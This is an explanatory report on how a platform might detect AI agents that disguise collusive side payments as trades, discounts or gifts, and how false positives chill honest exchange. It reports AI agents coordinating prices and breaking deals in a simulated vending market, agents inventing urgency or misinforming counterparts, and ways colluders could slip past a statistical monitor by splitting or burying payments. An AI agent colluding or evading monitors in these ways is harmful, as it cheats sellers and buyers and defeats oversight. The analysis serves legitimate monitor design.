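# False positives in detecting side payments between AI agents, and the honest exchange they suppress

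## What is a disguised side payment between AI agents, and what is a false positive?

An AI agent is a software system, built on an AI model, that acts for a user or a firm. This section concerns agents that bid, bargain and pay. When two of them deal with each other repeatedly, one may make a side payment, which is a payment meant to change what the other does in a separate game, auction or task, such as an auction that both could enter. Side payments can be harmless or useful, but a disguised side payment buys collusion, and the parties record it as an ordinary trade, discount or gift.

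Agents also trade, discount and give for ordinary reasons, with no collusive return. A monitor that looks for disguised payments has to search through these honest exchanges, and any that it treats as suspicious are false positives. These can also harm agents whose trades the monitor never flags, because agents who expect a cheap sale to look like a bribe have a reason to avoid making one, even when it would leave both sides better off.

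### Agents that already pay

Firms have begun to use agents built on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, to set prices, bid, negotiate and trade, according to *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026). Payment companies are building services for these agents. In June, Mastercard (2026) launched Agent Pay for Machines, which lets agents buy from and sell to one another within spending limits that their owners set. Some payments would be fractions of a cent. In one of the company's examples, a logistics agent pays for freight, reserves a loading bay and buys temperature data while a shipment is on the road.

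The amount of this commerce is harder to establish. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, measured x402, a protocol that lets an agent pay for a web resource in a stablecoin, a digital token pegged to the dollar. On one blockchain, Base, they counted 136.7 million payments between September 2025 and June 2026, worth $44.1 million in total, or about 32 cents each. In 21% of the payments, the money went from a wallet back to itself or around a closed loop, and in another 64% it moved between wallets linked by shared funding or matching addresses. Independent commerce came to at most $20.3 million, and only $187,861 demonstrably reached a service listed in the protocol's catalogue.

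Industry and regulators are cautious too. In the trade publication PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (September 2026), Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, describes consumers who shop with AI but do not yet let it control their payments. A month later, PYMNTS's *AI Micropayments Point to Crypto’s Role in Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes a practical market in very small automated payments, with the same reservation about its size. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, acknowledges in *AI and collusion* (2026) that the current reality of such agents "may be modest", though business interest in them has surged.

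### Collusion, and why it often needs a payment

Collusion is cooperation at the expense of a third party. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) gives the usual longer definition, in which several actors depart from the rules together to gain an advantage at others' expense. Two agents that share a delivery van to save fuel are cooperating without making anyone worse off, but if they agree in advance which of them will bid for a contract, they are colluding, because the agreement harms the buyer. Idowu and colleagues call the difficulty of telling beneficial cooperation from harmful collusion the boundary problem.

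AI agents have colluded in experiments. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* lists studies in which they kept prices above the competitive level, divided markets between them or coordinated in auctions. Most of that evidence is outcomes such as prices and profits, and a high price alone doesn't show whether the agents would punish a rival that undercut them. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a more direct case, in which Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, let three AI models run competing vending machines for a simulated year and email each other under pseudonyms. The models began to coordinate prices. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it.

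A price floor rewards every seller that keeps to it, but in an auction with a single winner, the agent that stands aside earns nothing. Suppose two agents can each do a job for $100, and the buyer will pay at most $140. If both bid, the price settles at about $110, and each agent, winning half the time, expects to make $5. If one stays out, the other can bid $140 and make $40. The agent that stays out gives up its expected $5, so it has no reason to do so unless its rival pays it at least that much. Any payment between $5 and $35 leaves both better off than competing would. Their joint gain of $30 comes entirely from the buyer.

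The agents could take turns winning instead of using a payment. This requires a steady run of similar contracts and a promise that holds until the next one comes up, whereas a payment settles the debt immediately. The vending-machine experiment gives some idea of how long such a promise may last.

Human bidders have arranged side payments and disguised them. In 2023 the CMA fined ten construction firms more than £60 million for rigging tenders for demolition and asbestos removal. The firms had used cover bids, which are designed to lose. One firm sent a rival its own pricing document and told it to "go some 8% to 10% above this". *Lessons learnt after demolition companies fined over £60 million for bid-rigging*, a CMA case study from December 2025, adds that five of the ten had each agreed at least once to an arrangement in which the winner would compensate the designated loser. Some of these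 five produced false invoices to hide the arrangement.

Demolition News' *CMA plot thickens* (2023) reports an admission of one such deal. A representative of the contractor Erith told the CMA that he had agreed to take a "back seat" in a tender in return for £500,000. A rival, McGee, won the tender for £21 million, and Erith then sent McGee a series of invoices, ostensibly for "reusable steel". Anyone who saw only those invoices would have seen a sale of steel. Emails, text messages and notebooks exposed the wider scheme, and one notebook listed projects with contractors' names and sums of money beside them.

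### Four forms of disguise

The steel invoices are an example of the simplest form, a sale at the wrong price. To recognise one, a monitor needs a benchmark price, its estimate of what the good would fetch in an honest trade. A price above the benchmark passes value to the seller and a price below it passes value to the buyer, so either can serve as a bribe, depending on which of the two is meant to receive it.

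A discount, like an underpriced sale, moves value from the seller to the buyer, but the seller gives a reason for it. The seller keeps its normal list price and takes something off for volume, loyalty or early payment. The monitor can easily see the size of the reduction, but it has to judge the reason, and a colluding seller can give any reason that honest sellers give.

A gift has no price. An agent might give away a dataset it no longer needs, or offer a free sample of a service. Firms do this to win customers, and an agent acting for a firm may do so for the same reason.

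The last form is a favour in kind, such as an hour of computing time or a better place in a queue. No money moves, so a monitor that reads only payment records will miss it, and one that reads more widely must still work out what the favour was worth.

A single transfer can also be part honest and part bribe. An agent may want the credits it buys and also get a discount on them as a reward for staying out of an auction. This report counts such a trade as a disguised side payment because the discount is payment for collusion.

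### A platform where agents bid and trade

Suppose a platform runs procurement auctions in which AI agents bid for buyers' jobs and the lowest bid wins. The agents also trade goods and computing credits with each other. Computing credits are prepaid rights to run software on someone else's machines. The agents make 100,000 of these trades a month at an average of $20, for a total of $2 million. This invented total is large for 2026, at about two-fifths of the monthly value that Ling and colleagues recorded for x402 on Base, including hollow payments.

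The platform's operator runs a monitor that can see every trade and bid. Public authorities often have less information. In *Rigged bids, real costs* (2026), Sarah Cardell of the CMA complains that the UK does not routinely collect procurement data in machine-readable form, even though screening for rigged bids depends on such data, especially the losing bids.

Suppose agent A charges agent B $18 for credits that normally sell for $30. This may be a clearance sale, because A bought more credits than it could use and they expire on Friday. Or B may have agreed to stay out of an auction that A wants to win, and the $12 discount is its fee. Using the figures above, that fee would leave A with $28 and B with $12, where each could have expected $5 from competing. The ledger shows the same seller, buyer, quantity and price in both cases. B's absence from the auction does not show which explanation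 is right either, since an agent may sit out an auction because it is busy.

### The two errors

A flag is the monitor's decision to treat a transfer as suspicious, whatever happens afterwards. Flagging A's clearance sale would be a false positive, and letting a real bribe through would be a miss. The letters in the table stand for the number of transfers of each kind in a month.

| | The monitor flags it | The monitor lets it pass |
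|---|---|---|
| Disguised side payment | Correct flag (*a*) | Miss (*b*) |
| Honest exchange | False positive (*c*) | Correct pass (*d*) |

Four rates follow from these counts:

- The false-positive rate is the share of all honest exchanges that the monitor flags: *c* / (*c* + *d*).
- The detection rate is the share of all disguised side payments that it flags: *a* / (*a* + *b*).
- Precision is the share of all flags that are correct: *a* / (*a* + *c*).
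- The base rate is the share of all transfers that are disguised side payments: (*a* + *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*).

Most of a monitor's flags can be wrong even when its false-positive rate is low. The false-positive rate is the share of honest trades that are wrongly flagged, while precision is the share of flags that are correct. If there are many honest trades and few bribes, even a good monitor can raise more wrong flags than correct ones. Precision therefore depends heavily on the base rate, the share of trades that involve bribes, which is hard to measure because colluders hide them. Cardell makes the same point about human bidders, saying that the CMA thinks bid rigging might cost UK taxpayers between £1 billion and £3.5 billion, but that no precise estimate is possible because the activity is secret and the cases that come to light may be a small part of it.

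The operator can choose the threshold, the strength of evidence at which the monitor flags a transfer, but it cannot directly choose the base rate. Suppose the only evidence is the gap between the price and the benchmark. A monitor that flags every sale more than 10% below the benchmark has a low threshold, and one that flags only sales at least 50% below it has a high threshold. A's sale to B was 40% below the benchmark, so the first monitor flags it and the second does not, whether the sale was a clearance or a bribe. Lowering the threshold therefore tends to raise both the detection rate and the false-positive rate.

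### What can follow a flag

The harm a false positive does to an honest agent depends on how the platform responds. The mildest response is a review, in which a person or a second system looks at the records. The platform bears most of the expense, and for a $20 trade, a few minutes of an employee's time may cost more than either side gained. The platform may also delay the transfer until the review ends. A delay hardly matters for a dataset, but it can make credits that expire on Friday worthless. It may also disrupt the kind of trade Mastercard wants to serve, where payments run in long chains at machine speed and one late payment may hold up the rest. Blocking the transfer cancels the trade. Suspension is the most severe response because it shuts the agent out of both the auctions and the side market, so an agent wrongly flagged over $12 can lose a month's work.

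Idowu and colleagues propose matching such responses to the strength of the evidence. A weak flag would bring closer scrutiny, a stronger one would bring an audit and limits on communication, and only strong evidence would bring sanctions. The sanctions would escalate from confinement to a limited set of trading partners, to temporary removal, to a permanent ban. They also describe trust scores that make an agent with a poor record less likely to win high-value business. If flags count towards such a score before anyone has checked them, even a flag that leads to no formal penalty will reduce an honest agent's chances of winning that business.

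Idowu and colleagues also warn that overly aggressive sanctions could make agents so conservative that they stop cooperating in legitimate ways. This loss of honest exchange because the parties fear a flag is called chilling. It appears in none of the table's four cells. If A has seen other agents suspended over cheap sales, it may let its spare credits expire, and then the monitor has no trade to judge. A platform could report fewer false positives every month only because its agents had stopped trading.

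## Why can the same payment help everyone or cheat a third party?

*Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) analyses payments that depend on what another agent does. In one game, such payments make both agents better off, and in another they take away nearly all of a seller's revenue. A platform could avoid judging payments, and so avoid false positives, by banning or allowing all payments between agents, but it would then either lose the benefits seen in the first game or permit the harm seen in the second.

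### Payments between learning agents

The model has two stages. First, each user gives their agent a payment policy, which sets how much it will pay each other agent in a round based on what all the agents did in that round. The agents then play the same game many times, as bidding agents do in online advertising. In each round, an agent earns its payoff from the game, plus what other agents pay it, minus what it pays them, with no outside money added.

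The agents are no-regret learners. Regret is how much more an agent would have earned by repeating its single best action in every round, with the other agents' actions unchanged. A no-regret agent may make mistakes early on, but its average regret per round shrinks towards zero over time. Many standard learning algorithms have this property, and Kolumbus and colleagues cite studies of large auction datasets in which bidders behaved broadly like no-regret learners. Agents built on language models may or may not have this property.

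### A payment that leaves both agents better off

Their opening example is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. An earlier version of the paper, *Paying to Do Better* (2024), gives these payoffs, with agent 1's first in each cell:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | 2/3, 2/3 | 0, 1 |
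| Agent 1 defects | 2, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

In every round, an agent earns at least 1/3 less by cooperating than by defecting. If it kept cooperating in a tenth of the rounds, its average regret would never fall below 1/30, so a no-regret agent must almost entirely stop cooperating. Both agents learn to defect and get 1/3 each, or 2/3 in total.

Now suppose agent 1 pays agent 2 slightly more than 1/3 whenever agent 2 cooperates. Agent 2 then does slightly better by cooperating, whatever agent 1 does, so it learns to cooperate. Agent 1 still does best by defecting, which earns it 2 minus the payment, or just under 5/3. Agent 2 ends up with just over 1/3. Both have gained, and their total has risen from 2/3 to 2.

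The total is also higher than the 4/3 that the agents would share if both cooperated. Agent 1 has in effect bought a concession from agent 2, and gains far more from it than agent 2 loses, as when an agent with an urgent job might buy another's place in a queue. Agent 1 keeps nearly all of the net gain.

For this arrangement to last, agent 1's user must also promise that agent 1 will pay the maximum allowed if it ever cooperates itself. This stops agent 2's user from bribing agent 1 to cooperate, and once the agents have learned, agent 1 almost never has to pay this penalty. Agent 2 can be the payer instead, but then the total is only 1, which is better than with no payments but worse than with mutual cooperation.

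Kolumbus and colleagues prove that in a wide range of games at least one user gains by introducing payments. Roughly, a user can profit by paying the other agents to help bring about a different outcome, if that outcome raises the players' combined earnings by enough to cover the payments needed. So when payments are possible, self-interested users will often want their agents to make them.

### Experiments with gifts, shared rewards and contracts

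Experiments suggest that such gains don't depend on one mathematical model. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six language models play four social dilemmas, games in which selfish play leaves everyone worse off than cooperation would. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, the models averaged 0.07 without help. The average rose to 0.80 when they could propose contracts with payments that depended on each player's actions, vote on them and play under the winning one. Contracts did better than handing the decision to a mediator (0.70), repeating the game with the same partner (0.59) or letting players see each other's past behaviour (0.32 at best).

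These gains were unequal across models. Gemini 3 Flash, run without reasoning, averaged 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes "overly nice". The games were small and played for points, so the scores are weak evidence of how large the gains would be in real commerce.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) used a richer game, where two agents spend coloured chips to cross a board. On half of the 80 boards, one agent could reach the goal alone while the weaker agent needed at least one of the other's chips, so the stronger agent had little reason to help. In one version, the agents could sign a contract before the game to transfer up to 20 points on reaching the goal, which let the weaker agent pay for help out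 of its later winnings. Overall, contracts the agents negotiated themselves could produce better joint results than ordinary trading.

Agents can also agree to share what they earn instead of paying for particular actions. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) calculate the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep while cooperation remains its best choice. In the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues use, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets nothing. Suppose each agent commits to giving the other a third of what it earns. An agent that defects against a cooperator then keeps 2, the same as it would get by cooperating. Against a defector, it gets 1 whether it cooperates or defects. If the agents share slightly more than a third, cooperation is the better choice in both cases. In larger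 groups, the share each agent can keep depends on who affects whom, and in some games the agents have to give up almost all of their rewards.

Even gifts with no conditions attached can help. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can forage alone for less. Learning agents often settle for foraging, because hunting fails if the partner stays away. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) reports that in games like this, agents were more likely to learn to hunt when they could give each other some of their own reward. Some other methods don't deduct the gift from the giver's reward, including LIO, as *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) points out. This makes LIO's results a poorer guide to agents that spend real money.

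### When payments fall short

Payments don't guarantee the best result even for the agents that make them. *Endogenous games and mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2005) studies players who can make binding offers before a game starts, of the form "if you do this, I will pay you that". Jackson and Wilkie find that the outcome is sometimes inefficient, even when everyone has complete information and contracts cost nothing to write. For example, as Tewolde and colleagues note, they show that promises each player can make alone will not bring about mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

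The model of Kolumbus and colleagues helps explain why. Suppose two cooperators get 2.5 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator gets 4 while the cooperator gets nothing. A player can pay the other slightly more than 1 to cooperate, defect itself, and keep almost 3, which it prefers to the 2.5 it would get from mutual cooperation. The players' total is then 4, twice what they would get without payments but less than the 5 they could have had by both cooperating.

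*Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that efficient outcomes of a certain type survive more often when two players take turns making offers than when they make them simultaneously. The contracts in *CoopEval* are joint agreements. Tewolde and colleagues prove that they can sustain mutual cooperation, although universal defection remains a possible equilibrium.

Who can pay also matters. In *The Formation of Networks with Side Payments*, Bloch and Jackson (2004) study players who form links with one another. If players can pay only for their own links, then in many settings every equilibrium is inefficient. For example, a link between two firms might benefit a third firm that has no way to pay for it.

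### The same kind of payment in an auction

In these examples the players either gain or fail to gain as much as they could, but in an auction they can gain at the seller's expense. Suppose a seller repeatedly auctions an item worth $10 to one bidder and $8 to another. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If both bid what the item is worth to them, the $10 bidder wins, pays $8 and is $2 better off.

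Kolumbus and colleagues construct a payment policy for the high bidder that changes this result. If the high bidder's agent bids exactly $10, the high bidder pays the other agent a small sum, say one cent, for bidding zero. If its agent bids anything else, the high bidder pays the other agent a very large sum, so $10 is the only sensible bid for its agent. The other agent could then win only by paying more than the item is worth to it, so it learns to bid zero and take the cent. The high bidder wins and pays the seller nothing.

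The theorem covers any number of bidders and any no-regret agents. It assumes that the two highest values differ, that users know one another's payment policies, that these policies stay fixed long enough for the agents to learn, and that the agents can make very large payments. Under these conditions, making no payments is not an equilibrium, and the seller's revenue vanishes in at least one approximate equilibrium. Kolumbus and colleagues do not model how users would find that equilibrium. They note that learning agents collude to some degree in second-price auctions even without payments, so the payments may not cause the whole loss.

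In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid. Here the result covers a narrower class of no-regret agents, called mean-based, which usually choose whatever would have worked best so far. For any number of such bidders, an arrangement without payments is again unstable. With two bidders, Kolumbus and colleagues also prove that in every equilibrium of the payment game, both bidders are better off and the seller earns less.

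To prove this, they let the high bidder pay the low bidder for every bid of zero. The best payment for the high bidder is half of the low bidder's value, or $4 in the example. Neither agent then bids more than $4. The low bidder bids zero 60% of the time, and it wins about 29% of the auctions with its other bids. Simulations of 100,000 auctions with a standard learning algorithm closely matched the predicted pattern of bids. Their formulas give these average results per auction:

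| | $10 bidder's gain | $8 bidder's gain | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price, truthful bids | $2.00 | $0 | $8.00 |
| Second-price, with payments | $9.99 | $0.01 | $0 |
| First-price, no payments | $2.00 | $0 | $8.00 |
| First-price, with payments | $3.60 | $4.00 | about $1.81 |

The bidders gain exactly what the seller loses in the second-price auction, but less than the seller loses in the first-price auction, because there the item sometimes goes to the bidder who values it less. That waste is about 6% of the item's full value in this example and can reach about 9%.

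### Who counts as a player

Kolumbus and colleagues also prove that when a game has only two players, no equilibrium with payments leaves either of them worse off than they would be without payments. A user who was worse off could tell their agent to return every payment it received and make no others. The two agents would then be playing the original game, and the user would get back their original earnings, so an arrangement that harms the user can't be an equilibrium. With three players this reasoning can fail, because a player harmed by a payment between the other two may have no profitable way to counteract it.

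The theorem's guarantee covers only the players. If their actions affect no one else, as in the prisoner's dilemma above, an equilibrium with payments harms nobody. In a two-bidder auction, the only players are the bidders, and both gain from the payments. The seller isn't a player, so it has no payment to return and no way to cancel the deal. The earlier rule about when a user profits from payments has the same limitation because it is based on the players' combined earnings. Money taken from a seller raises those earnings as much as newly created value does.

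*Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) studies cooperation between AI agents in games where the total payoff is fixed, so any group's gain is someone else's loss. In one game, each of three players gets a third if all choose the same action, but if one player differs, that player gets nothing and the other two get half each. Two players can therefore gain from an alliance only at the third's expense. Hughes and colleagues found that ordinary learning agents failed to form such alliances, and that agents able to sign contracts did better in a simple model of economic competition. Such an alliance is successful cooperation for its members, but the excluded player would have good reason to call it collusion.

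Giving every affected party a veto prevents a side payment from cheating any of them. In *Stabilizing Welfare-Maximizing Decisions via Endogenous Transfers*, Kavner (2026) studies group decisions in which agents can pay each other to support an option, but a default applies unless they all agree. In one example, five agents get a total of 13 from the default and 17 from an alternative. Only the fifth agent prefers the alternative, which would raise its payoff from 3 to 11. It pays three of the others a total of 4 to cover their losses, and the remaining agent loses nothing. All five can then accept the alternative, and the fifth agent ends up with 7. Kavner proves that under this rule, the agreements that no group would want to change always produce the highest total. For other voting rules, Kavner proves only limits on which groups could upset an agreement. The unanimity result doesn't cover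 a deal between bidders in an auction, because the seller has no veto over it.

A payment that harms an outsider isn't necessarily collusive, because honest trade can also cost outsiders money. Suppose agent A sells expiring credits to agent B at a clearance price of $18, and B would otherwise have paid agent C the usual $30. A gains $18 and B saves $12, while C, whose costs are $25, loses a $5 profit. A and B could compensate C in full and still be $25 better off together. If the same discount instead pays B to stay out of the auction, the agents gain only what the buyer loses, and compensating the buyer would leave the agents with nothing. Economists call this a compensation test. It separates payments that create value from payments that only move it, although competition law may forbid a rigged bid without requiring this calculation.

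Banning payments would prevent the collusion in these auctions, but it would also leave the agents in the prisoner's dilemma with a total of 2/3 instead of 2. Allowing every payment would preserve that gain but expose sellers to the loss from collusion. Kolumbus and colleagues point out that conditional payments are already widespread and largely unregulated on some blockchains, where trading bots pay to have particular transactions processed first. These payments support several strategies for profiting from price differences or manipulating prices, some of which would be illegal in traditional markets.

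To allow helpful payments and stop harmful ones, an operator would need to know how each payment affected people outside the deal, which a ledger of payments doesn't show.

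## Why do honest trades, discounts and gifts look like side payments?

If a ledger shows that agent A sold agent B computing credits for $18 when agents generally pay $30 for them, A appears to have given away $12. But those credits may have been worth more or less than $30 to A and B.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a study of bargaining between language models, compares prices with those private values instead. Each side has a reservation price, the most the buyer would pay or the least the seller would accept. The fair price is the midpoint between the two, where both sides gain equally. A's expiring credits are worth nothing to A, and B would otherwise pay $30, so the midpoint is $15. At $18, A has done slightly better than B. The monitor can't repeat this calculation because bargaining agents have good reason to keep their reservation prices private.

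### Reasons for an odd price

Fresh food prices can vary for many honest reasons. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *How MIT Students Taught AI Agents to Trade* (2026) describes NegotiateAI, a marketplace where agents are to trade produce for growers and buyers. Strawberries last two or three weeks, and bargaining by phone routinely takes half that time. NegotiateAI's agents start negotiating only if a buyer and a seller are compatible on price, quantity, timing, location and quality. Two boxes might sell at very different prices on the same day because one is riper, has further to travel, or must leave the warehouse by evening. A monitor with access only to the prices couldn't explain the discount.

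A bundled sale can look like side payments even when the monitor knows what every item is worth. Suppose A sells B credits and a dataset together for $50, which matches their benchmark prices of $30 and $20. If the agents' software records the sale as $18 for the credits and $32 for the dataset, the ledger appears to show a $12 payment from A to B on the credits and another from B to A on the dataset.

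Sellers also charge less per unit for large orders, and they give discounts to regular customers because keeping a customer is usually cheaper than finding a new one. But collusion is easier within a small group that deals repeatedly, as Idowu and colleagues note, so the history that explains a regular customer's discount also makes it more suspicious to a monitor.

Two agents may also fix a price in advance, only to share the risk of price swings. B might promise to buy A's spare credits every month at $24, whatever the market price. When credits cost $30, A appears to be paying B $6, and when they cost $18, B appears to be paying A $6.

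### How far bargaining can move a price

Agents can settle on different prices for the same good, on the same date and terms, because some bargain better than others. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had language models bargain over real cars, homes and electronic goods. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, the average discount varied by up to 14.9 percentage points depending on which model was selling. Weaker sellers made up to 14% less profit than in negotiations between equally capable agents, according to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*. Some sellers accepted less than the wholesale cost, and some buyers offered more than the retail price. These agents had only misjudged a deal or ignored an instruction, but a colluding pair might use similar prices to move money.

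The models in that study are now old, and newer ones make fewer such mistakes. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts, using nine models in three tiers of ability. The weakest tier agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest almost never did.

Strong models may still divide the surplus from a trade very unevenly. The surplus is what the good is worth to the buyer minus what it is worth to the seller. When both agents used the same model, buyers got on average 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. With Qwen3-Max on both sides, the buyer's share was 91%. Some models also do worse when there is less to bargain over. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), Gemini-2.5-Flash got only 17% of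 the surplus as a buyer when it valued the goods least, but 30% when it valued them most. The stronger o3 got between 44% and 50% at every valuation.

Urgency affected the split of the surplus more than the choice of model did. Liang and Xu told the agents how fast a deal would lose value with each round of delay. Buyers got 71% of the surplus when the deal lost value slowly for them and quickly for the seller, and 40% when the rates were reversed. A firm can choose how urgently its agent bargains, and the record of a sale would not show that choice.

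Users' instructions also affect how good a deal an agent gets. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran about 120,000 negotiations between agents that all used GPT-4o-mini but followed instructions written by different human competitors. When they reached a deal, warm agents got less and dominant ones got more. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for agents that bought and sold the same used car. The agents' results varied at least as much as those of people bargaining for themselves. The text of the instructions explained about 63% of the variation, and better models made little difference.

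A monitor that reads agents' messages to find the reason for a price can be misled, because honest agents sometimes give false reasons. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that had only written preferences with agents that could consult a simulated user. In a simple sale, agents with a user earned 35.8% more. Across all seven games, the share of agents that misinformed the other side, invented urgency or brought in terms outside the deal rose from 2.6% without a user to 5.5% with one. One agent threatened to go to other buyers when there were none.

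### Gifts without a collusive return

A seller that uses free samples to win customers will naturally offer computing time to agents with large budgets, who may also be its rivals in the largest auctions. A gift to a rival looks like a bribe, even if the seller only wants the rival as a customer.

Reciprocity is harder still to judge. If A gives B a dataset in March and B gives A a discount in May, they may be on good terms. But a bribe and the favour it buys can also be weeks apart, so the monitor has to decide whether the discount was given in return for the dataset and, if so, whether that was wrong.

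Sometimes an agent gives something away because its user told it to. Nothing in the market explains such a gift, and the monitor may never see the instruction.

### Project Deal

Several of these cases occurred in *Project Deal*, an experiment that the AI company Anthropic ran in December 2025 and published in April 2026. Sixty-nine employees let agents running on Claude, Anthropic's model, buy and sell belongings for them. Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to trade and at what price. Each agent then had $100 to spend and traded without further contact with its user.

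Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each agent had an even chance of using the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, meaning that the employees exchanged the goods their agents had traded. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

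In the parallel markets, different agents could sell the same object at different prices. A broken folding bicycle went from the same seller to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling and for $38 when Haiku was. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and got $65 after several buyers bid the price up. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and let a buyer talk it down to $35.

A price monitor would have had no obvious benchmark for a ten-year-old bicycle in need of repair. Against a benchmark of $65, the $38 sale would have been 42% too cheap, much like A's sale of credits, and against a benchmark of $38, the $65 sale would have been 71% too expensive. Both prices are 26% from the midpoint of $51.50, so a monitor that used the midpoint and flagged only gaps of more than a third would have flagged neither. Asking the employees would not have helped either. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant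 fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06.

Other deals made little commercial sense. One agent offered a free day with its user's dog. Another was allowed to spend up to $5 on a gift for itself and bought 19 ping-pong balls for $3. A third bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. In a ledger, the day with the dog is something valuable given for nothing, and the other two are payments for goods the user didn't need, as in a sham sale.

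The agents' messages could have made these deals look more suspicious. The agent selling the ping-pong balls said it loved the idea of their going to "a fellow Claude", which a suspicious reader might take for favouritism between copies of the same model. The real reason for the purchase was in the user's instructions, which a platform's monitor might not have. During the discussion about the dog, an agent said it had replied late because it was busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the role of a person online.

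The bicycle and the ruby are extreme examples. Anthropic also compared 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other. Opus got $3.64 more on average, and the mean price across all four markets was about $20. The sample was small and self-selected, and the participants were colleagues with little reason to bargain hard, so prices between firms' agents might vary more or less. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices after Anthropic adjusted for higher asking prices, which is hard to reconcile with the results of Vaccaro and colleagues and of Imas and colleagues.

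### Separating a payment from ordinary variation

A simple model can show how well honest variation hides a bribe:

observed deviation from the benchmark = honest variation + side payment

If we assume that honest prices follow a bell curve around the benchmark, with a standard deviation of 20% of the benchmark, about two-thirds of them fall within 20% of it. The true standard deviation will differ between goods. In the used-car experiment, the seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could buy for $22,000, so they had no reason to agree on a price more than 10% from the $20,000 midpoint. Prices for the bicycle and the ruby varied by more than that.

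Detection depends on the separation, which is the side payment divided by the standard deviation. Suppose the monitor flags underpriced sales with a false-positive rate of 5%. On a bell curve, 5% of values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations below the average, so the threshold is 33% below the benchmark. For credits with a benchmark of $30, the monitor flags any price below about $20, including A's honest clearance sale at $18.

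Now suppose a bribe lowers the average price by 20%, or $6, to $24. The $6 is enough to keep B out, because B expected to make only $5 by competing in the auction. The separation is 1, and only 26% of bribed sales fall below the threshold and are detected. If the bribe lowers the price by 60%, the separation is 3 and 91% are detected.

The monitor can do better by averaging several trades between the same two agents. If honest variation is independent from one trade to the next, high and low prices partly cancel out, and the standard deviation of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of trades. For nine trades, it is a third of 20%, or 6.7%. If each trade includes a 20% side payment, the separation is again 3 and the detection rate is 91%. The false-positive rate here is the share of groups of nine honest trades that the monitor flags.

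| Trades pooled | Side payment in each trade | Separation | Detection rate at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% of the price | 1 | 26% |
| 1 | 60% of the price | 3 | 91% |
| 9 | 20% of the price | 3 | 91% |
| 9 | 6.7% of the price | 1 | 26% |

The last row shows how colluders could respond by spreading the 60% payment from the second row over nine trades. The monitor's detection rate falls from 91% to 26%, even though it pools all nine. Colluders could also hide the money in a larger trade. A $6 bribe is 2% of a $300 sale, and the monitor would catch it 6% of the time, hardly more often than it flags an honest sale.

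A bell curve doesn't account for gifts. A free item is priced 100% below its benchmark, which is five standard deviations. If honest prices followed a bell curve, one would fall that low about once in 3.5 million trades, or once every three years on a platform with 100,000 trades a month. Yet a single week of Project Deal included a free day with a dog. A monitor that relied on the bell curve would treat every gift as almost certainly a bribe.

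### When the benchmark is wrong

Pooling works because the honest variation in one trade is unrelated to that in the next. An error in the benchmark is the same every time, so it doesn't cancel out. Suppose A's credits run on slower machines and honestly sell for an average of $27, but the monitor's benchmark is still $30. All of A's sales then look 10% cheaper than they are, and the false-positive rate rises:

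| Trades pooled | Correct benchmark | Benchmark too high by 10% of its value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 13% |
| 9 | 5% | 44% |
| 25 | 5% | 80% |

Pooling more trades makes the problem worse, because the average becomes more precise and the monitor can set its threshold closer to the benchmark. With 25 trades, the threshold is only 6.6% below the benchmark, and A's honest average is below the threshold.

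A monitor that knows how inaccurate its benchmarks tend to be can allow for this, but it will then miss more bribes. If benchmark errors have a standard deviation of 10%, keeping the false-positive rate at 5% cuts the detection rate for nine pooled trades with 20% side payments from 91% to 51%. Pooling more trades can't raise the rate above 64%.

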